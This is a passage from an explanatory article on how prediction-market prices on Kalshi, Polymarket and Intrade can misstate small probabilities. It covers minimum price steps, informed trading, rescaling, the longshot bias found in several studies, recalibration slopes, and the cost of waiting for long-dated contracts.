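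The step also limits how narrow the spread can be. For an event with a 1.5% chance, the closest quotes on either side are 1 cent and 2 cents, so the ask is twice the bid even if every trader agrees on the chance and there are no fees.

On an exchange with a minimum price step of 1 cent, no contract can trade below 1 cent. Suppose everyone knows that an event has a 0.3% chance. Anyone who buys YES then pays more than three times what the contract is worth. People who want to bet against the event can't offer more than 99 cents for NO, so they have to queue at that price instead of outbidding one another. A researcher who later compared 1-cent contracts with outcomes would find them badly overpriced and might blame the traders' judgment rather than the price step. It is safer to read a price of 1 cent on such an exchange as "about 1% or less".

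Smaller steps reduce the problem. With steps of a tenth of a cent, there would be 49 prices below 5 cents, and the lowest would imply a probability of 0.1%. Kalshi's *Fixed Point Migration* now provides for prices in fractions of a cent. Even with steps that small, the same problem remains for events with chances of a few in a thousand, so it helps to know the step size before interpreting a small price or price change.

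### Traders who know more than the maker

Makers have a reason to keep the spread wide even where the minimum price step would allow a narrow one, because a taker may know something they don't. In the standard theory, which the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom set out for stock markets in 1985, a maker who can't tell informed takers from the rest loses money to the informed ones and must recover it through the spread.

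Suppose the chance of an event is 3%, a tenth of takers know the outcome, and the others buy YES and NO equally often. Then 55% of takers buy YES if the event is going to happen, and 45% do if it isn't. Each YES purchase therefore multiplies the odds on the event by 55/45, or 1.22, and a maker who wants to break even has to ask for 3.6 cents. Each NO purchase divides the odds by the same number, which gives a bid of 2.5 cents.

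The odds-ratio formula removes exactly this pattern, so using it is justified here in a way that it wasn't for a bookmaker. For quotes of 2 and 4 cents, it gives a probability of 2.8%. But informed traders could account for the whole spread only if about 18% of takers knew the outcome. That seems far too many four years before settlement, so the minimum price step and the makers' own profit probably explain much of the spread.

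*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) looks for informed trading in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. It compares "single-name" markets, which concern one company or person, with "broad-based" markets on subjects such as inflation or share indices, where no individual is likely to have decisive private knowledge. It opens with a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity members bought NO, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30 before the market settled at NO.

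Trades moved prices significantly more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones, and almost all of the movement lasted, which suggests that the trades reflected information rather than a temporary shortage of offers. The theory then predicts much wider spreads, but Bartlett and O'Hara found them only modestly wider. Makers earned more per contract in single-name markets (1.91 cents) than in broad-based ones (0.82 cents).

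Makers usually hold their contracts until settlement, so one informed trade can cost them the full difference between the trade price and the settlement value of zero or one dollar, which is more than any realistic spread would cover. In single-name markets, they lost 23 cents on a losing contract and gained 16 cents on a winning one, but they won 63% of the time. Takers bought too much YES in markets that mostly settled at NO, and their overpayment covered the makers' losses to informed traders.

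A narrow spread is poor evidence that a price is accurate. If takers are too keen on YES, the bid, the ask and the midpoint can all be too high. None of the margin-removal formulas can detect this, because they only choose a point between the two quotes.

### When the YES prices add up to more than 1

An exchange usually splits a question with many possible answers, such as who will win an election, into a separate yes/no market for each candidate. The true probabilities add up to 1 if exactly one candidate can win, but the YES prices often don't.

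Suppose the favourite has a bid of 60 cents and an ask of 61, the runner-up has a bid of 33 and an ask of 34, and twelve outsiders have no bids and asks at the 1-cent minimum. The asks add up to $1.07, including 12 cents from the outsiders, while the bids add up to 93 cents. Last-traded prices could give almost any total in between, because the trades happened at different times and on different sides of the spread.

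Traders can correct a total that is too high only when the YES bids add up to more than a dollar. They can then buy NO on every candidate. With n candidates, all but one of the NO contracts will pay a dollar, so the traders are certain to receive n − 1 dollars. On an ordinary exchange they have to wait for settlement, and with 20 candidates they would tie up about $19 to earn a few cents.

Polymarket shortens the wait in some of these events by letting holders convert NO shares into YES shares on the remaining outcomes plus cash, as *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes. With three outcomes, a NO share on A and a NO share on B convert into a YES share on C plus one dollar. Both holdings are worth two dollars if C wins and one dollar if A or B wins.

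For example, YES bids of 50, 40 and 16 cents add up to $1.06. A trader can buy the three NO contracts for 50, 60 and 84 cents, or $1.94 in total. Converting the first two gives the trader a dollar and a YES on C, which can be merged with the NO on C for a second dollar. The trader makes 6 cents immediately, or about 3 cents after Polymarket's taker fee on an election market. Competition for this profit should keep the bids from adding up to much more than $1.03.

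Conversion doesn't limit the asks in the same way. In the fourteen-candidate example, the bids total less than a dollar, so buying NO on every candidate would make no profit, and the twelve outsiders can stay at 1 cent.

### When it is valid to rescale

Dividing each price by the total makes sense only if exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. Bürgi and colleagues describe Kalshi events that don't meet this condition. In the inflation market, "above 0.2%" and "above 0.3%" both pay if the figure is 0.4%. In a market on which phrases the chair of the Federal Reserve will use at a press conference, any number of contracts can win. If the prices of ten such phrases add up to $4.20, they imply that traders expect about four of the phrases to come up, so rescaling the prices to add up to 1 would be a mistake.

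Prices for overlapping thresholds have to be subtracted instead. If "above 0.2%" costs 60 cents and "above 0.3%" costs 32 cents, the price of exactly 0.3% is 28 cents, because the statistics agency publishes the figure to one decimal place. Similarly, if contracts cover whether something will happen by the end of 2028, 2029 or 2030, the differences between their prices give the price of it happening in 2029 and in 2030.

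A list can also leave out possible answers. Suppose a market lists three companies as candidates to reach a goal first, at 20, 15 and 10 cents, and every contract settles at NO if none of them does. The missing 55 cents may be a fair price for "none of these", and rescaling the prices to add up to 100% would raise the leading company's implied probability from 20% to 44%.

Even when the list of candidates is complete and only one can win, dividing each price by the total assumes that every price is too high by the same proportion. In the fourteen-candidate example, rescaling the asks lowers the favourite from 61% to 57% and leaves the twelve outsiders with a combined 11%, although their prices may reflect only the 1-cent minimum. Midpoints do better here. If a missing bid counts as zero, they already add up to exactly 1 and give the outsiders a combined 6%. That 6% still comes entirely from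 the price step, because a contract with no bid and a 1-cent ask has a midpoint of half a cent however small its chance is.

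## How strong is the bias on Kalshi and Polymarket, and can past results correct it?

The midpoint between a 2-cent bid and a 4-cent ask overstates the probability if traders in such contracts overpay for YES. Kalshi and Polymarket publish their trades, so researchers can test for this by checking how often contracts at similar prices have paid out, using hundreds of thousands of settled contracts. Their results for contracts below about 10 cents range from a loss of more than 60% to a gain of 4%, and much of that range comes from differences in how they average the contracts.

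### Kalshi contracts in their last ten days

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 YES contracts on Kalshi, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. For each contract they recorded the last trade before closing. If the contract was already trading earlier, they also recorded the last trade 24 hours before that, 48 hours before, and so on, back to ten days. Counting both the YES and the NO side of each trade, they had 313,972 prices. About two thirds were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

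Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, including takers' fees. Losses shrank as the price rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. If buyers of 3-cent contracts lose 60% on average before fees, those contracts pay out 1.2% of the time.

Across all prices, the average return before fees was −20%, even though traders only pass money to each other before fees. The average can be negative because it gives every purchase the same weight, whatever its price. Suppose a YES contract at 3 cents pays out 1% of the time. On average, the buyer of YES loses 2 cents, or 67%, and the buyer of NO at 97 cents gains 2 cents, or 2%. The gain and loss cancel out in cents, but the average of the two percentages is −32%.

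Takers lost 31% on average and makers lost 10%. Takers also bought more of the contracts with the worst returns, including 57% of those priced at 10 cents or less. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%. Bürgi and colleagues sorted the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in all five, including the most heavily traded.

### Did the bias fade in 2025?

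Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias weakened in the first four months of 2025. They fitted a straight line to the profit on YES contracts before fees, with both profit and price in cents:

profit = α + ψ × price

If prices were unbiased, α and ψ would both be zero. A negative α and a positive ψ mean that cheap YES contracts lose money and expensive ones do better. An expensive YES contract is the other side of a cheap NO contract, so the same line also gives the chance that a 3-cent NO contract pays out.

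| Sample | α | ψ | Chance for YES at 3 cents | Chance for NO at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prices | −1.74 | 0.034 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Ten days before closing | −1.68 | 0.038 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | −1.79 | 0.048 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 2025 | −1.85 | 0.021 | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The fall in ψ from 0.048 to 0.021 is the evidence that the bias weakened. But α, which matters most for cheap YES contracts, hardly changed. By these lines, a 3-cent YES was as overpriced in 2025 as in 2024, and only cheap NO contracts were priced more accurately. This looks more like a preference for YES than for longshots, and Bartlett and O'Hara also found a preference for YES among Kalshi's takers.

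The line is a rough guide at the lowest prices, and at 1 cent it implies a negative chance. The yearly estimates are also uncertain. Kalshi's 1-cent minimum price may explain some of the losses at closing, but probably not all of them, because the line fitted to prices ten days before closing gives nearly the same result for YES.

### Who posts an offer and who accepts one

Bürgi and colleagues built a model to explain why makers and takers both lose on cheap contracts, and why takers lose more. Each trader has an estimate q of the chance and chooses the action with the highest expected profit. Taking YES at the ask earns

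q − ask − fee

on average, by the trader's own estimate. Posting an offer at the bid earns more if someone accepts it, which happens with probability θ:

θ × (q − bid)

On the four-year contract, taking YES costs 4.27 cents, including Kalshi's old fee. Suppose an offer to buy at 2 cents has a 60% chance of finding a seller. A trader who puts the chance of the event at 5% expects to make 0.73 cents by taking and 1.8 cents by posting the offer. Taking is better only for someone who puts the chance above about 7.7%. Takers therefore have more extreme beliefs than makers and pay more for the same contract.

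Disagreement of this kind can't explain the makers' losses. If traders' beliefs were right on average, makers would profit from the takers' extreme views, and they would profit most on cheap contracts, where a gain of a cent or two is large compared with the price. In the data, makers lost money on exactly those contracts. Bürgi and colleagues therefore assume that the average belief sits between the true chance p and 50%:

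average belief = p + β × (0.5 − p)

Of the many combinations of model settings tested, the best-fitting 5% all had β between 0.06 and 0.12. The preferred version uses β = 0.09, a 60% chance of a match, and beliefs that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. It reproduces the returns of both groups across ten price bands.

The model is much less convincing as a way to correct a single low price. With β at 0.09, its traders on average give a 1% event a 5.4% chance and an impossible event a 4.5% chance. The bell curve of beliefs also has almost a third of traders giving the 1% event a negative probability. Bürgi and colleagues accept some impossible beliefs as a simplification and treat them as uncommon, which is reasonable for events nearer 50% but not for events this unlikely. The model does support the narrower claim that some overstatement of small chances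 is needed to explain why makers lose too.

### Why a larger Kalshi study found smaller losses

The bias looks much milder in Jonathan Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* (2026), which covers 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025. Contracts trading at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost 16% on average. Bürgi and colleagues' line implies a 3.4% chance of winning at that price, or a 31% loss. Across all trades, Becker reports returns of −1.12% for takers and +1.12% for makers, compared with −31% and −10% in Bürgi and colleagues' study.

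The two studies' results probably differ mainly because the studies weight contracts differently. In Becker's study of trades, a contract that changes hands 100,000 times can count 100,000 times. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, it counts at most eleven times on each side, and a quiet contract can count just as often. Becker's data also include the rest of 2025, when sports betting grew rapidly on Kalshi, and sports prices close to a game tend to be well calibrated. For a quiet contract with a wide spread, Bürgi and colleagues' method gives the more relevant comparison.

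Becker's results also suggest that cheap YES contracts in particular are overpriced. Buying YES at 1 cent lost 41% on average, so these contracts paid out about 0.6% of the time. The minimum price may also explain part of that loss.

### Gains and losses from the same Polymarket trades

On Polymarket, even whether the result is positive or negative depends on how it is averaged. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They compared the price of every purchase in a settled market with the final payout, as if the buyer had held the contract to the end. Purchases below 10 cents made up 18% of all purchases but only 1.2% of the money spent.

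Below, a "group" means all the contracts that Polymarket lists under one event, such as an election. A contract listed alone is a group of one.

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.8% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.3% |
| Every group | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.4% |

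The same purchases can show an average gain or an average loss, depending on the weighting. Suppose longshot buyers gain 20% on average on ten contracts listed alone and lose 10% on ten groups of nine contracts. If each lone contract counts as a group and every group counts equally, the average is a gain of 5%. If every contract counts equally, the average is a loss of 7%, because 90 of the 100 contracts are in the large groups. If every dollar counts equally and buyers spend 95% of their money in the large groups, the average is a loss of 8.5%.

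Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe separated these effects in the real data. Giving each group equal weight, instead of each contract, raised the return by about 10 percentage points. Weighting the groups by the money spent on longshots then lowered it by 23 points, because buyers spent the most in groups where longshots did badly.

The actual pattern by group size is less regular than in the example. Contracts listed alone make up four fifths of the groups, and longshots among them lost 2.3%. Longshots gained 47% in groups of two to five contracts and lost 12% in groups of more than 25. Groups of two to five are only 9% of all groups, but leaving them out turns the overall 4.1% gain into a 0.4% loss.

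A few extra winners can cause such large swings at low prices. Longshot buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents per contract, so a winner returned about 85 times its cost. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before their data ended, the 6% loss per contract became a 31% gain, while the loss per dollar grew slightly, to 24%.

### A loss on average doesn't always mean the price is too high

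The contract-by-contract results contain another puzzle. Longshots lost 6.3% on average, yet they paid out 0.24 percentage points *more* often than their prices implied.

Both can be true because the same pricing error is a larger percentage of a low price. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of paying out, while another costs 8 cents and has a 9.5% chance. Their expected returns are −50% and about +19%, which average about −16%. But the first price is half a point too high and the second is 1.5 points too low, so on average the prices are half a point too low.

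Results from prices close to 3 cents are therefore a better guide for correcting a 3-cent price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe give figures closer to that price by leaving out purchases at 2 cents or less. Between 2 and 10 cents, buyers lost 24% per dollar (interval 13% to 35%) and 4% per contract. At a 3-cent price, those losses imply chances of 2.3% and 2.9%, both well above the 1.4% from the Kalshi line.

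Takers did worse than makers here too. Counting contracts equally, buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost 31% when they accepted a seller's price and 3.5% when they posted their own offer. More trading didn't correct longshot prices, as losses per dollar were largest, at 29%, in the contracts with the most previous trading. Losses were also no smaller in groups where Polymarket lets traders convert NO shares, although conversion should make overpriced longshots cheaper to sell.

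### Tech contracts and the other categories

The overall averages also combine subjects with very different results. An asterisk marks a return whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Category | Longshot return, contracts equal | Longshot return, dollars pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto | −15%* | −13%* |
| Politics | −16%* | −46%* |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |
| Finance | −3% | −72%* |
| Weather | −25%* | +25%* |
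| Culture | −26%* | −19% |
| Tech | −21%* | −19% |

Crypto and politics show the clearest bias, with losses on longshots and gains on favourites under both methods. Sports contracts show no such pattern and make up about half of the total, so they pull the overall loss towards zero. Weather contracts show a loss per contract but a gain per dollar.

In Tech, the two methods give similar losses, 21% per contract (interval 6% to 36%) and 19% per dollar (interval from a 42% loss to a 4% gain). A 20% loss would mean that a contract priced at 3 cents has a 2.4% chance of paying out. This correction is modest and comes from a small sample of 3,656 settled contracts, many of which belonged to the same groups.

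### Multiplying the log-odds by a slope

Average returns give one correction for a whole range of prices. Logistic recalibration instead fits a curve to past prices and outcomes, and then uses it to convert any new price. Its simplest version multiplies the price's log-odds by a calibration slope b, which gives a corrected probability

p* = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

For a two-outcome contract, this is the same as applying the power formula with an exponent estimated from past results and then rescaling so that YES and NO sum to 1. Goto and colleagues fitted football odds in the same way.

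*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le divided the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject, time to closing and trade size, and fitted a slope to each. The average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before closing and 1.32 for trades more than a month before. Prices were therefore about right in the last hour but too close to 50% more than a month ahead.

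At a price of 3 cents, the odds against the event are 97 to 3, or about 32.3 to 1. Raising 32.3 to the power 1.32 gives 98, so the corrected chance is about 1 in 99, or 1.0%. Kalshi's political contracts had a slope of 1.73 in the same range. Using that slope as the exponent gives odds against of 409 to 1 and a corrected chance of 0.24%.

| Trades more than a month before closing | Kalshi slope | 3 cents becomes | Polymarket slope | 3 cents becomes |
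|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.73 | 0.24% | 1.08 | 2.3% |
| Sports | 1.74 | 0.24% | 1.34 | 0.95% |
| Crypto | 1.36 | 0.89% | 1.07 | 2.4% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 0.85% | – | – |
| Finance | 1.20 | 1.5% | – | – |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 3.4% | – | – |

The choice of exchange alone changes the corrected chance of a political event by a factor of more than nine. Le gives no slope for technology because the Kalshi data have no such category and the Polymarket data put technology launches under "Other" with celebrity events and memes.

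### How much of the 0.24% depends on the method?

The slope is only half of Le's correction. The full version also adds an intercept, a:

log-odds of p* = a + b × log-odds of p

A negative intercept means YES contracts win less often than the slope alone implies, and Le warns that users must keep the intercept unless it is close to zero. The 1.0% and 0.24% figures assume it is zero. With a slope of 1.32, an intercept of −0.5 would lower the 1.0% to 0.6%, and +0.5 would raise it to 1.7%. The other Kalshi studies found a preference for YES, which is a reason to expect the intercept to matter.

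Large trades also strongly affect the political slope. Across all times to closing, Le found a slope of 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The 1.73 in the table weights each trade by its size. Weighting all trades equally lowered the political slopes by 0.33 on average. If the reduction is the same more than a month before closing, the slope there is 1.40, and a 3-cent price corresponds to a probability of 0.8% instead of 0.24%.

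This may be one reason Bürgi and colleagues don't find an especially strong bias in politics. Their ψ for political contracts is smaller than for most other subjects and not significantly different from zero, although their fitted line still shows cheap political YES contracts losing money. Their prices also come only from the last ten days before closing, but Le's political slopes were already well above 1 that close to closing.

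Le checked whether the long-range slopes arise only because different contracts trade at different times. Among 2,859 contracts that traded at every stage, from more than a month before closing to the last day, the slope beyond a month was 1.63 for politics and 1.37 for sports. The political result therefore holds up fairly well, while a changing mix of contracts seems to explain a good part of the 1.74 slope for sports.

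### Below 5 cents and beyond a few months

Le fitted the slopes only to prices between 5 and 95 cents, so using them at 3 cents assumes that the same curve continues below that range. When Le repeated the analysis with prices down to 1 cent, the slopes varied with subject and time in much the same way. This gives the assumption some support, but a curve that fits well overall can still be wrong at very low prices.

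Polymarket's cheap contracts provide a more direct check. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted every contract equally, purchases at each price level from 4 cents to just under 50 cents paid out less often than the price implied, as expected with a slope above 1. But for purchases below 10 cents, the gap was never more than 0.53 percentage points and changed sign from one price to the next. By contrast, a slope of 1.32 implies a gap of 2 percentage points at 3 cents.

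This shows that a bias in the middle of the price range doesn't necessarily extend to the lowest prices. It doesn't refute the long-range slope, because the Polymarket figures combine all times to closing, and most of the contracts were about sports or crypto, where many questions settle within days.

The "more than a month" category has a similar problem because it covers everything from five weeks to several years. Le's Kalshi trades run from July 2021 to December 2025, so a contract could appear in the data four years before closing only if someone traded it in the second half of 2021. The slope for this category therefore comes almost entirely from much shorter waits. It may also partly reflect the cost of tying up money, which depends on the length of the wait and not on how well traders judge chances.

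### Slopes don't transfer easily

A correction fitted in one setting can fail in another, even on the same exchange. Moshrefi fitted the same curve to 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey. The exponent was close to 1 for much of each contract's life, including from four hours to 30 minutes before closing, but jumped to about 1.3 in the last ten minutes. Le's average slope for all subjects instead moves towards 1 as closing approaches. On Polymarket, Le's political slope was 2.08 between two days and a week before closing, but only 1.08 more than a month before closing. Le suspects that a cluster of contracts on the 2024 American election caused the peak.

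Le also tested how well the overall pattern predicts slopes that were not used to fit it. When Le left out one of the 216 combinations at a time, the pattern explained 71.5% of the variation. When Le left out a whole subject, the predictions were poor. The method can therefore fill a gap within a subject it already covers, but it gives little guidance for a new kind of question.

The most useful test of recalibration is whether it improves forecasts for contracts that settle later. Qiu and Qiu (2026) ran this test in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, using contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. They fitted a flexible curve to 1,585 city-days from December 2025 to May 2026 and tested it on 310 city-days in July. The average log-loss fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other accuracy scores also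 didn't improve significantly.

In the earlier months, contracts at 10 cents or less were slightly too expensive 30 to 48 hours before the temperature peak. Qiu and Qiu found that buying NO against them in July would have lost 0.13% before fees, so the earlier bias could no longer be exploited. Contracts between 75 and 95 cents had a larger error in the final 12 hours, but they were too expensive, whereas the usual bias makes such contracts too cheap, so correcting them with a single slope above 1 would have made the forecasts worse.

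This test was short and covered only one kind of contract, and most of the low prices in it needed little correction. Recalibration might help more where the bias is larger, but nobody has yet shown that it does for long-dated contracts. I would not rely on the 0.24% figure for those contracts, because the same method gives 2.3% on another exchange.

### How many contracts would it take?

Millions of trades can provide little evidence about calibration, because all trades in a contract have the same outcome and contracts in the same group often depend on the same result. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors of the slopes were about 50 times as large as they would be if every trade were independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this is like having 1/2,500 as many trades. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades are therefore roughly equivalent to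 2,000 independent ones, spread over every price and time to closing. Le estimates that about half of the variation among the 216 slopes is noise.

It takes roughly 400 independent events to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance with reasonable confidence. Suppose we observe 400 unrelated contracts, each priced at 3 cents. We expect 12 to pay out if the price is right, and four if the true chance is 1%. A simple rule is to conclude that the price is too high if six or fewer pay out. If the true chance is 3%, we would wrongly conclude this about 4% of the time. If it is 1%, we would correctly identify the overpricing about 89% of the time.

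Smaller differences take far more events to detect. At similar error rates, telling 2% from 3% takes about 2,100 events, and choosing between the two Kalshi corrections, 1.0% and 0.24%, takes about 900. If contracts come in sets of five that win or lose together, each total is five times as large.

Kalshi has enough short-dated contracts for such a test, so the bias in the last ten days before closing is well established. Political contracts far from closing supply too few independent cases. Le's Kalshi political trades come from only 850 groups of related contracts, so finding 400 independent cases would require nearly half of those groups to include a contract priced close to 3 cents more than a month before closing. Fitting a slope to all prices avoids this shortage by using evidence from mid-range prices, but it assumes that the fitted curve has the right shape at 3 cents.

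The wait for results is a further obstacle with four-year contracts. If an exchange listed 100 unrelated contracts a year at 3 cents, listing 400 would take four years, and the last ones would take another four to settle.

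## What does a wait of years do to the price of an unlikely event?

A four-year wait changes the price of an unlikely event and delays the evidence about whether that price was right. Even people who are sure the event won't happen have no financial reason to buy NO contracts if their money could earn more elsewhere over those four years, so the price of YES can stay too high.

### How expensive can an impossible event be?

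A trader who is certain that an event won't happen sees a NO contract as a guaranteed dollar at settlement. That dollar is worth D today, so the trader will pay at most D for NO. Buying NO at D is the same as selling YES at 1 − D, so the trader won't sell YES for less than that. If enthusiasts push the price of YES up to 1 − D, nobody has a reason to push it back down.

If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a four-year wait gives

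D = 1 / 1.04^4 = 0.855

An impossible event can therefore trade at up to 14.5 cents. This ceiling, 1 − D, rises with the length of the wait and with the return available elsewhere:

| Wait | 1% a year | 4% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2 cents | 1.0 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 1 year | 1.0 cents | 3.8 cents | 6.5 cents |
| 4 years | 3.9 cents | 14.5 cents | 23.7 cents |
| 10 years | 9.5 cents | 32.4 cents | 49.2 cents |

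The price reaches the ceiling only if enough people want YES. On the four-year contract, someone is offering YES at 4 cents, which is the same as offering to buy NO at 96 and earns 1.0% a year if the event doesn't happen. A maker who could earn 4% elsewhere would post that offer only if the exchange paid interest on the position, or if the maker expected to sell early or had some other motive. So we can't correct a 3-cent price by subtracting the 14.5-cent ceiling.

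### Why dividing the YES price by D goes wrong

A long wait has probably made a YES price of 3 cents too high. Dividing it by D, on the grounds that every contract pays out later, would raise the estimate further, to 3.5%.

The two sides of the market can't both carry a discount, because anyone can merge a YES and a NO into a dollar immediately. If q is the chance of the event, discounting both sides would price YES at q × D and NO at (1 − q) × D, which add up to D. With a four-year wait at 4%, the pair would cost 85.5 cents, and traders would buy pairs until the two prices added up to a dollar. Any discount on one side therefore raises the price of the other.

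For an unlikely event, the discount mostly lowers the price of NO, because NO buyers supply nearly all the money. If they insist on the full discount, NO costs (1 − q) × D, and the price of YES is

1 − (1 − q) × D = q × D + (1 − D)

If the event has a 1% chance of happening, NO costs 84.6 cents and YES costs 15.4 cents. Less than a cent of the YES price comes from that chance, and the other 14.5 cents come from the wait. Dividing the price of NO by D and subtracting the result from 1 gives the event's probability.

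### Beliefs that lead to no trade

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added a wait to Manski's model of traders with limited budgets. If YES costs p, it is worth buying only if q × D is more than p. NO is worth buying only if (1 − q) × D is more than 1 − p. Anyone whose belief satisfies neither condition stays out, which gives a no-trade range from

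1 − (1 − p) / D to p / D

The range is 1/D − 1 wide at every price. With a one-year wait at 4%, that is 4 percentage points, so at a price of 20 cents the range runs from 16.8% to 20.8%. With a four-year wait, it is 17 points wide. At a price of 3 cents, it would then run from −13.5% to 3.5%, so even someone certain that the event won't happen would not buy NO.

When the price is low, most of the range of beliefs at which the wait deters trading lies below the price, so the wait deters more potential NO buyers than YES buyers. Page and Clemen prove that a small discount on the delayed payout then raises the price if more traders hold beliefs just below the price than just above it.

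If traders' beliefs are spread evenly, say from 0% to 10%, the wait reduces trading instead. The price is 9.1 cents both without a wait and with a one-year wait at 4%, but the wait makes 40% of the traders drop out. With a four-year wait, trading stops, because NO buyers need YES to cost at least 14.5 cents and even the most optimistic trader values it at only 8.5 cents. Page and Clemen conclude that markets on events a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one.

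### What happened on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested the theory on Intrade, an early prediction-market exchange. They used 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets, most of which lasted more than a month, and grouped related markets into 597 sets. They drew ten trades from each set so that a heavily traded presidential election would count no more than a lightly traded market.

| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | Political markets |
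|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The curve fitted to all the markets is equivalent to a calibration slope of about 1.25, close to the 1.32 that Le found on Kalshi more than a month before closing. Prices were less accurate with more than 100 days to go, in both political and other markets, as the theory predicts. Trading volume made no significant difference.

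But the cost of waiting seems too small to explain the whole bias. The markets were open for an average of 205 days. If traders wanted a return of 4% a year over that period, the NO side of a 20-cent contract would imply a chance of about 18%, not 15.3%. Discounting alone would explain the 15.3% only if traders wanted about 11% a year, or 17% in political markets. Page and Clemen also acknowledge that traders may have had better information as settlement approached, which would produce a similar pattern.

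They then checked whether anyone could have profited from the bias. They fitted a curve to the older half of the markets and tested two trading rules on the newer half. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every contract below it returned 9.55% on average. A more detailed rule based on the fitted curve returned 5.25%. The first rule's profit disappeared for traders who discounted future money at 25% a year, and the second rule's profit disappeared at 15%. Those rates are high, but a successful gambler who could reuse the money many times a year might well have them.

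The model fails at the lowest and highest prices. If savings accounts pay 5%, it predicts no trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents with a year or more to go, but Intrade had such trades. Prices near zero and near one dollar also looked well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that the traders who remained at these prices may have been gambling for fun or trying to influence what others thought.

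This is less reassuring about a 3-cent price than it seems, because the estimate for each price also drew on trades at prices up to 10 cents away. A chance also can't fall below zero, so a 3-cent price can be at most three percentage points too high. An error that small is hard to see on a calibration chart, even if the true chance is only 0.5%.

### Measuring the discount with near-certain contracts

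Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the cost of waiting from traders' misjudgments by studying contracts whose outcomes were in very little doubt, such as a Polymarket question on whether the Earth is flat. If NO on such a question costs 97 cents with a year to go, the missing 3 cents must mostly be the cost of waiting.

They selected markets open for at least two weeks in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days, and left out those that later reversed sharply. Because some of the remaining prices could still reflect real doubt, they looked only at the highest prices for each length of wait, where doubt should be smallest, and converted the gap between those prices and a dollar into an annual return.

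They then tested whether this discount explained the errors in long-dated prices. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, the gap between the payout rate and the price grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every 100 days of waiting. The table shows how much of that growth disappeared after they divided the prices by the estimated discount factor.

| Prices used to estimate the discount | Average annual rate | Reduction in the growth | Reduction when tested on other events |
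|---|---|---|---|
| The highest | 3.06% | 48% | 56% |
| Cut-off at the top 0.1% | 4.36% | 60% | 67% |
| Cut-off at the top 0.5% | 6.89% | 88% | 93% |

The 48% figure is the safest. A looser cut-off includes prices that reflect more doubt, so the correction removes some of that doubt along with the discount for waiting. Leaving out markets that later reversed is also a problem, because traders couldn't know in advance which ones would. Part of the apparent return for waiting may have been compensation for the risk of a reversal.

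For waits of more than 180 days, the correction reduced the average squared gap between prices and payout rates by only 20%. Discounting therefore explains much of why these prices become less accurate as the wait lengthens, but most of the error remains after correcting for it.

Over a four-year wait, the three rates would put the ceiling on an impossible event's price at 11 to 23 cents. These figures are extrapolations, because most of the evidence comes from much shorter waits. The estimated rate also varied with the length of the wait, levelling off at about 20 days and rising again at around 230 to 260 days.

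### How conversion lowers the ceiling

Gebele and Matthes left out the Polymarket events in which traders can convert NO shares, because conversion releases most of the money early. Suppose nine of an event's ten candidates have almost no chance. A trader who buys one NO share on each of the nine can convert them into eight dollars and one YES share on the favourite, so only one dollar stays tied up until settlement.

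The nine NO contracts then share a single discount. In general, if a trader can convert m near-certain NO contracts, their average price is about

1 − (1 − D) / m

A four-year wait at 4% annual interest adds an average of 1.6 cents to the YES price of each of the nine outsiders, compared with 14.5 cents for a contract listed alone. Conversion fees weaken the effect.

Prices followed this pattern. Over most waits, near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar in convertible events than in other events. Among convertible events, these contracts traded closer to a dollar when there were six to eight outcomes than when there were three to five. A longshot in a long list of candidates therefore usually needs a smaller correction for the wait than an equally unlikely outcome in a standalone question.

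### Would anyone bet on Jesus returning?

Polymarket's question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" shows how the wait for settlement can keep the price of an unlikely event at several cents. Gebele and Matthes report that NO cost about 96 cents for months. A trader who bought at that price earned about 4.2% by settlement. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that traders staked $3.3 million over the year, most of it on NO.

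*Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), a blog post published three days after the market opened, explains why nobody had corrected the price. YES then cost about 3 cents. To push it down to 1 cent, a trader would have had to keep more than $1 million in NO contracts until the end of the year for a profit of about $13,000, much less than the same money would have earned in American government bonds.

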